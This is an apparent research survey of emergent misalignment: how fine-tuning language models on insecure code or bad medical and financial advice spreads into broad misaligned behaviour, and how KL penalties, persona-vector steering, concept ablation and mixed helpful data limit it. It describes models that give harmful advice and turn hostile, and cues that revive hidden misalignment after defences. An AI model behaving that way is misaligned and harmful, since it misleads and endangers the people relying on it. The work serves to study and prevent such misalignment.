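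However, the figures of 93% and 38.6% are not directly comparable, because progress means the change in a task test score for code but the fall in training loss for medical advice. Suppose training raises the probability of one trained answer from 2% to 99%. When the probability reaches 50%, the model has made 49% of the gain in probability but 82% of the reduction in loss. With long answers, the share of the loss reduction could instead be the smaller of the two, because the loss also falls as the model learns wording and format.

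The two datasets may also produce different kinds of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers less often when its own "misalignment direction" was removed from its activations, but more often when the direction removed was one found in an insecure-code model with the same base. A difference in timing between code and medicine could therefore arise because the models learn different changes, rather than the same change at different speeds.

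### Style before alignment

Other behaviour can change before alignment does. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) divides emergent misalignment into several behavioural changes. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and deteriorated last, about 97% of the way through training, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

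Schreiber and Goldstein take this as support for their own order, although their safe checkpoints come much earlier, at around half of training. But the order could also reflect how easy each change is to detect. A new style is visible in almost every answer, whereas a small shift towards harmful answers may not be noticeable until many answers have crossed a threshold. A single underlying change could produce that sequence if the style measure levelled off, but not easily if the style began to revert while alignment continued to fall.

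A sudden change in the direction the network's weights move during training would be better evidence for a second stage, because it would not depend on how anyone scores the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues looked for such a change in Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each step, they compared the direction the trained weights had moved over the previous five steps with the direction they moved over the next five.

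The weights turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, as earlier work had reported, but not in the later phases. Such turns did not consistently accompany misaligned answers. Rao and colleagues also found that 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model almost immediately, but this effect largely disappeared once they made the safe answers about as long as the risky ones. So how quickly alignment appears to change can depend on a superficial feature of the data.

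### Misalignment keeps rising as the loss falls

Zhang and colleagues, who measured overlapping activations, also compared misalignment with training loss. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on insecure code, bad advice about money, medicine and car maintenance, and answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. In most cases, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. In some cases the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. They note that misalignment scores fluctuated more when the loss was small.

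If misalignment has a logarithmic relation to the loss, rising by a fixed amount each time the loss halves, it can appear to rise late in training. For a single answer with probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*. Raising *p* from 50% to 93% reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.073, which is about 3.3 halvings. Raising it from 93% to 99% reduces the loss to 0.010, another 2.9 halvings. The last 6 percentage points of task performance would therefore add almost as much misalignment as the previous 43.

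Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution, a run that learned the financial advice equally well but spread less. They tried 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training. Some lowered it smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest such advantage.

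| Test questions | Number | Largest advantage in alignment (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 |
| General questions | 24 | 9.9 |
| General questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Harmful requests | 24 | 14.4 |
| Harmful requests | 320 | 1.5 |

The advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, which suggests that most of it was noise. On the 320 harmful requests, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84. This is close to a matched-strength comparison, and it gives no sign that the schedule changes breadth separately from strength. But the test was weak, because the cyclic schedules that shared a learning rate had nearly identical loss curves, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules may never have reached different solutions.

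Their activation measurements may explain why some tests would respond sooner than others. When a prompt overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning, its activations shifted more like theirs during fine-tuning. Adding the training prompts' average shift to a new prompt's original activations moved them closer to their fine-tuned values in the middle layer, though not always in the final one. If a new prompt receives a larger share of this shift, its answers should cross any given threshold earlier. But the measurements were taken only before and after training, so they do not test this directly.

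Evidence from longer training is mixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment in ordinarily fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.9% after one pass over the data, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a penalty on selected internal features kept misalignment down for one pass, but the misalignment eventually returned as training continued.

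### One line can look like two stages

Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with those of Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that in-domain and out-of-domain rates fall on one line after a probit transform. If training longer only moves a model along that line, there is no separate stage in which breadth catches up. But the same line can look like two stages when the rates are expressed as percentages.

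The table uses invented numbers. All three tests have a slope of 0.8 in probits, but their intercepts are −0.5, −2 and −3. A lower intercept represents a test further from the training data.

| In-domain rate | Near test (−0.5) | Far test (−2) | Farthest test (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 57% | 9% | 1% |
| 93% | 75% | 21% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 91% | 44% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 68% | 30% |

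On the far test, the out-of-domain rate rises from 21% to 44% as the in-domain rate rises from 93% to 99%, so misalignment appears to roughly double when the task is already almost fully learned. On the near test, the behaviour spreads from the start. Solve-Then-Generalize and Generalize-First could therefore be the same process measured with a far test and a near one, which would also explain how one run can show both.

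Grading criteria can also create or remove the appearance of stages. With their own judge, Mukherjee and colleagues recorded in-domain rates of up to 98% for unsafe medical advice. With the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment, the rates peaked at 25.4% in-domain and 17.5% out-of-domain, and the results still lay close to a straight line. Strength nearly reaches its ceiling under the first judge while breadth can still grow, but under the stricter criteria neither gets near a ceiling, and both would seem to grow together.

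### What the line leaves unexplained

Saturation alone does not account for the insecure-code results. On the far test, a model with an in-domain rate of 93% already misbehaves 21% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 completions per model, easily enough to distinguish 21% from, say, 2% in the control. On the farthest test, the rate at the same in-domain rate is only 3.4%, which would not differ significantly from 2%. It reaches 30% by the end only if the in-domain rate climbs to 99.9%. A single line with this slope can therefore look like a late onset if the final model almost always writes insecure code.

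This condition matters for the runs with 100% in the first table. DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 200 wrote code as insecure at step 8 as at the end, but its final alignment score was 4.42 points below the control's. If its insecure-code rate was close to 100% at both times, its margin could have kept growing without visibly changing the rate. If the rate was 60% at both times, breadth increased while strength stayed the same, which no single line could explain. The relative measure of progress is 100% in either case, so it can't distinguish between them.

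The method for deciding when a model becomes misaligned adds to the uncertainty, because it relies on statistical significance and a large difference can still fail to be significant. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 ended 1.34 points below its control but did not count as misaligned (*p* = 0.205), while Qwen3-235B with the same seed ended 1.02 points below its control and did count (*p* < 0.001). A "safe" checkpoint from a model with noisy results could therefore be more misaligned than an "unsafe" checkpoint from another model.

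The rule for choosing the safe checkpoint also tends to pick late checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the end of training and took the first checkpoint without a significant difference. Suppose a model is misaligned at its last four checkpoints, and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one test misses the misalignment is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the rule would then call a misaligned checkpoint safe.

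The studies also cover different models and data. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice and sycophancy, while consistent misalignment from insecure code appeared only above 200 billion parameters. They tested finished models, whose learning rate had completed its scheduled decay. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not completed that decay, so it may not behave like the final model from a shorter run.

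### Does stopping early separate strength from breadth?

If strength and breadth always change together, stopping early only weakens the overall effect of training, and lowering the learning rate would do the same. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save checkpoints of GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service provides only the final model, so they retrained it at 3% of the default learning rate. This kept 97.7% of its task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. The result does not establish separability, because the farthest test in the invented example shows almost the same pattern: reducing the in-domain rate from 99.9% to 97.6% cuts the out-of-domain rate from 30% to 8%, a reduction of 74%.

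Early stopping may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their models adversarial system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of the user's text, in this case telling the model to be evil, for example. The table shows the share of misaligned completions.

| Model and instruction | Secure-code control | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
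| Qwen3-235B, three adversarial prompts | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The early-stopped Qwen model was much closer to the fully trained one than to the control. The behaviour had apparently already spread, but too weakly to show up in answers to ordinary questions. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its control, but the 9-point gap is about two standard errors with 240 completions per condition, so some misalignment may have remained. These prompts also measure how fragile a model has become in general. When the prompt mentioned code, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more misaligned completions than the early-stopped one.

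Schreiber and Goldstein already have most of the data needed to choose between one process and two. They could plot the probit of the misaligned-answer rate against the probit of the insecure-code rate for every checkpoint. A single process should give a straight line throughout the run. If there is a separate second stage, the misaligned-answer rate should stay level while the insecure-code rate rises, then start to rise too. Both axes would need error bars, and the medical runs would need a test of the task instead of the loss.

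If the coding rate is at its ceiling, the plot cannot show whether strength and breadth are separable. Researchers would need a graded measure of strength, such as the gap in log-probability between insecure and secure versions of the same program. They could then compare a model from a run stopped early with a model from a finished run at a lower learning rate, choosing models with the same gap. A consistent difference in misalignment between such pairs would show that the timing of training changes breadth at a fixed strength, which is separability in the third sense.

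## Training a behaviour to stay narrow

In most of the fine-tuning runs described so far, the loss did not penalise changes to a model's answers to unrelated questions. If strength and breadth are separable in the third sense, adding such a penalty should keep a behaviour narrow without weakening it. Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

### A penalty on change outside medicine

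After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, a chat model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The rate of bad advice was about the same on medical topics missing from the training data, so the behaviour covered medicine as a whole.

Mixing in good advice from other domains did not separate the rate of bad medical advice from the rate of general misalignment. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Reducing general misalignment to zero took twelve good examples for every bad one, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

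They therefore penalized change directly, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives token *i* a probability of *q_i* and the fine-tuned model gives it *p_i*, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *p_i* ln(*p_i*/*q_i*)

This is zero only when the two models agree on every token. Suppose there are two possible answers and the original model gives the harmful one a probability of 1%. Raising that to 2% produces a divergence of 0.004, while raising it to 40% produces 1.2. (Swapping *p* and *q* gives different values, but the divergence is still zero only when the models agree.) The training loss became

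loss on bad medical advice + *λ*·(divergence on questions outside medicine)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as questions about other domains, such as finance, keeping their structure as similar as possible. Each had a good and a bad answer, and the penalty applied to both.

With this penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The method worked with LoRA matrices of rank 1 and rank 32, where the rank is the number of independent directions the matrices can use, and with a single trained vector added to the activations. All of these acted on one middle layer, but Soligo says adapting every layer gave similar results. *em-bad_medical-narrow*, by cds-jb, describes a narrow medical model made from Qwen3-14B with the same kind of penalty.

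A behaviour can therefore be strong without being broad, although the narrow and general solutions were only roughly matched in strength. According to Turner, the general solutions gave more bad answers to held-out medical questions than the narrow ones did. But a modest difference in strength could hardly explain why the narrow solutions gave no bad answers to general questions. On a probit line with a slope of 1, reducing the rate of bad medical answers from 60% to 50% would only reduce the general rate from 40% to about 31%.

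### Why the narrow solution is not the default

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways. They first multiplied each trained weight change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data. The narrow solution usually needed a larger weight norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. Similarly, in the two-input example, leaving the second input unchanged required a larger weight change.

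They then added noise to the trained weights *x*, replacing them with

*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²)·*x* + *ε*·*y*

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*. At *ε* = 0.6, for example, 80% of the original weight change remains. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's at every level of noise.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical data without the penalty. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

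The higher medical loss under the penalty is the weaker evidence, because adding a second goal to training should be expected to make the result on the first somewhat worse. The return to the general solution is better evidence, because by then the model was training on the medical data alone. Conversely, adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow. The final breadth therefore depended more on the current loss function than on where training started, so a developer who wants a narrow behaviour has to keep the penalty in place during any further training on the same data.

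### Breadth too weak to see

Some models trained under a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the experimenters scaled up the weight changes from training. These models had learned the broad direction, but too weakly for it to show. Models trained under a stronger penalty stayed narrow after scaling.

A weak penalty can easily leave such a residue. Suppose that moving the weights a distance *s* in a broadly misaligned direction lowers the medical loss by *g*·*s*. For small changes, the divergence on other questions grows with the square of the distance, as *k*·*s*²/2. The total change in loss is

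−*g*·*s* + *λ*·*k*·*s*²/2

which is lowest at *s* = *g*/(*λk*). Making the penalty ten times as strong makes *s* ten times smaller, but *s* reaches zero only if the model finds another way to fit the medical data, so that *g* drops to zero.

The table gives an invented example in which every margin starts at −8. Training adds 10 to the medical margin. It adds 2 to the general margin under a weak penalty and nothing under a strong one.

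| Weight change multiplied by | Medical rate | General rate, weak penalty | General rate, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 99.999% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 50% | 0.03% |

An evaluator who asked the unscaled models a hundred general questions would probably see no misaligned answers from either. Coverage is zero for both at any ordinary threshold, but relative breadth in logits is 0.2 for the first model and zero for the second. Scaling up the weight change raises this difference above the threshold. Real networks do not respond this evenly to scaling, and a large enough change could damage any model, so the strongly penalized models are needed as a control.

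Soligo, Turner and colleagues also produced narrow behaviour without a penalty by training for many passes on a handful of examples. This worked with about 4 different examples at rank 1 and 15 to 25 at rank 32. With 5 examples at rank 1, broad misalignment sometimes appeared. The narrow models gave bad medical advice much less often than models trained on the full dataset, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

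These models may have looked narrow only because the behaviour was weak, or they may have stored the few cases, as a lookup-like account predicts. Scaling up their weight changes would help to distinguish these explanations. Soligo also observed that training an adapter in one of layers 29 to 31 (out of 48) can give a narrow but weak solution, which raises the same question. Mukherjee and colleagues also found less spread after training late layers, but they compared models of similar strength.

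### What an "if medical" condition costs

Turner suggests that the narrow solution fits worse because it needs a condition, roughly "if the question is medical, give bad advice", while the general solution gives bad advice whatever the topic. If the narrow solution occasionally misclassifies a medical question, it gives the trained answer a very low probability, which makes the loss on that question large.

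For example, suppose a general model gives every trained answer a probability of 90%, so its average loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A narrow model gives a probability of 95% on the 97% of questions it classifies as medical and 1% on the other 3%. Its average probability is higher, at 92.2%, but so is its average loss, at 0.188. Almost three-quarters of that loss comes from the 3%.

One objection in the public discussion of these results was that language models are good at recognizing medical questions. A model in doubt could also treat a question as medical, which might lead it to give some bad dental advice but not to praise dictators. One reply was that the condition need not fail outright to have an effect. A model that is 95% sure a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental would have to give the bad answer a slightly lower probability than an unconditional model would. An experimenter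 could check this by testing whether narrow models are less confident in bad advice when a question looks less medical.

Even if that prediction holds, it would only explain why a narrow behaviour spreads to borderline questions. A broader problem is that every training question is medical, so the data contain no case where the condition is false. Another participant in the discussion compared this with changing a model's personality, which takes less data than teaching it to behave differently when a prompt contains a password. To learn a conditional behaviour, the model must find which inputs go with which outputs, whereas a personality change can apply to every input. The penalty on other domains supplies the missing non-medical cases.

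Turner also argues that the chat model already has a strong concept of misalignment, so extending that concept is easier than attaching a condition to it. This raises the question of why bad medical advice and hostility to people belong to one concept. One suggestion was that pretraining text often describes people who do many bad things or none, so "a stereotypical villain" is a useful idea for predicting that text. Soligo agreed that the question is open.

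A third explanation concerns how the data were made. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned in a "narrow" and "plausible" way. A model trained on that advice might reproduce all of it by absorbing the equivalent of the instruction, which would be longer if it included "only for medical questions". The participant who proposed this thought that a small change in personality was enough to produce the text, not that the text carried a hidden trace of its author. Training on bad advice written by many different people would test whether having a single source matters.

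If training favours the general solution because it requires a smaller change to the weights, a model with more freedom to change its weights might stay narrower. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found some support for this. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code with LoRA matrices of different ranks. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while the measured rate of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. Full fine-tuning produced almost no misaligned answers.

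These insecure-code rates are too low to show much about breadth at high strength. The pattern also depended on the model and the data. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment at any rank, and full fine-tuning of the largest model on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers. More freedom to change the weights therefore did not by itself keep the bad medical advice narrow. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to how close each dataset already is to the model's representation of a misaligned persona.

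### Other ways to limit the spread

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared methods a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. One was a KL penalty calculated on the training data instead of on data from other domains. Another added a "persona vector" for evil to the activations during training, so that training would not have to build it into the weights. A third mixed in ordinary helpful answers equal to 5% of the harmful data.

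The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B after training on two of their datasets.

| Method | Code, general questions | Code, in-domain | Medical, general questions | Medical, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.01% | 51.60% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty on training data | 0.38% | 25.69% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| Persona vector | 0.08% | 51.28% | 0.17% | 29.67% |
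| Random helpful answers | 0.58% | 51.69% | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| Selected helpful answers | 0.30% | 52.80% | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The KL penalty reduced both strength and breadth, because it discouraged any change in the model's output on the examples it was supposed to learn. It also prevented the model from learning to solve algebra problems with redefined operators, which the model solved about a third of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty's effect therefore depends on which examples it is applied to, as well as on how large it is.

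To select the helpful answers, Kaczér and colleagues scored each one by

(average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + a small constant)

A high score means the aligned model predicts the answer much better than misaligned models do. Including such answers in training penalises a broadly misaligned solution. The researchers also removed refusals, which had made the models' answers to general questions less coherent.

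The selected answers allow a comparison at nearly equal strength. The in-domain rates are within 1.2 points of the undefended ones and far from the ceiling, while the general rates fall by more than 90%. However, each figure comes from one run, and the in-domain test used only 30 questions per dataset.

Kaczér and colleagues found that adding even random helpful answers reduced breadth without reducing strength, whereas Soligo, Turner and colleagues had little success with mixing in other data. The studies used different models and added different kinds of data. Kaczér and colleagues also kept all 5,400 harmful examples. If the earlier mixtures replaced bad examples with good ones, they would have reduced the amount of bad advice too.

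Another approach prevents training from using a chosen concept. If *h* is the list of activations at a layer and *d* is a direction of length 1, concept ablation replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*d*)·*d*

Ablating the direction *d* throughout fine-tuning sets the activation along it to zero, so the model has to learn the task in some other way. The experimenter then tests the model without the ablation. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

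*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a low-rank fine-tuning experiment in which ablating a persona direction cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction left it at 4.4%. The reduction therefore seems to depend on removing the right direction. The model also kept its narrow coding skill. These results support separability in the third sense and give some support for the fourth, because a direction can be a part of the network that breadth depends on more than the narrow skill does. But some misalignment remained, so the direction did not account for all of the spread.

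Subtracting a direction during training can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. The increase occurred with three random seeds, and steering in random directions did not produce it. They conclude that removing a direction works when the direction is a shortcut for a task like insecure coding, but can backfire when the direction is one part of a larger solution.

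A simpler possibility is that the weights compensate for the steering. Suppose the loss is lowest when the activation along *d* is 3. If the experimenter subtracts 2 during training, the weights learn to supply 5, and all 5 remain when the steering stops. If the experimenter adds 3, as with a persona vector, the weights don't need to supply any. Ablation holds the activation at zero, so changing what the weights supply along *d* can't lower the loss. This would also explain why, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ablation reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, even though steering had increased it with the same kind of data and fine-tuning.

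### Misalignment that depends on context

A behaviour may also be rare on standard questions because the questions lack some feature of the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of preventing or reversing emergent misalignment: mixing harmful data with harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and training with an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Each greatly reduced misaligned answers to standard questions, often to almost zero. The misaligned answers returned when prompts resembled the training context, though at very different rates.

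GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With a cue from the training context, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the data and 25.0% at 90%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the cue.

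In models trained with the added instruction, that instruction could bring misalignment back, and so could some harmless instructions of a similar form. Training a model on answers it had written itself, or including its reasoning in the data, generally reduced the effect without eliminating it. In several experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on secure code stayed aligned when given the same cues, so the cues alone did not cause the misalignment.

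The misaligned answers were also more extreme than anything in the training data. The behaviour therefore appeared in a narrow range of contexts but still involved a broad range of harms. A developer who measured only the range of contexts would conclude that the training had kept the behaviour narrow.

A cue might work in either of two ways. The model may have a weak misaligned tendency in all contexts, which the cue raises above the threshold, or it may have learned a strong tendency that applies only in certain contexts. Scaling up the weight change would help distinguish the two. A weak general tendency should then appear in answers to standard questions, as it did in the models trained under a weak KL penalty, while a conditional one should still need the cue.

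Cues can also undo much of the protection gained by mixing general safety data into training. In *ContextLift* (2026), 34–38% of answers were misaligned after ordinary training on security, legal or medical data, compared with 1.9–5.6% when the training included general safety examples. Adding one sentence about the training domain to the question raised the rate again in the models trained with safety examples.

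| Training domain | Misaligned answers with an everyday sentence | Misaligned answers with a sentence about the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Legal | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| Medical | 11.7% | 58.2% |

*ContextLift* proposes placing safety examples in contexts taken from the training data. This removed most of the misalignment, while repeating the safety examples did not help. The remaining misalignment occurred on prompts whose added sentence implied a request about the training domain. Some of those prompts may be cases the training covered, where a model trained to give bad advice on that subject would be expected to give it.
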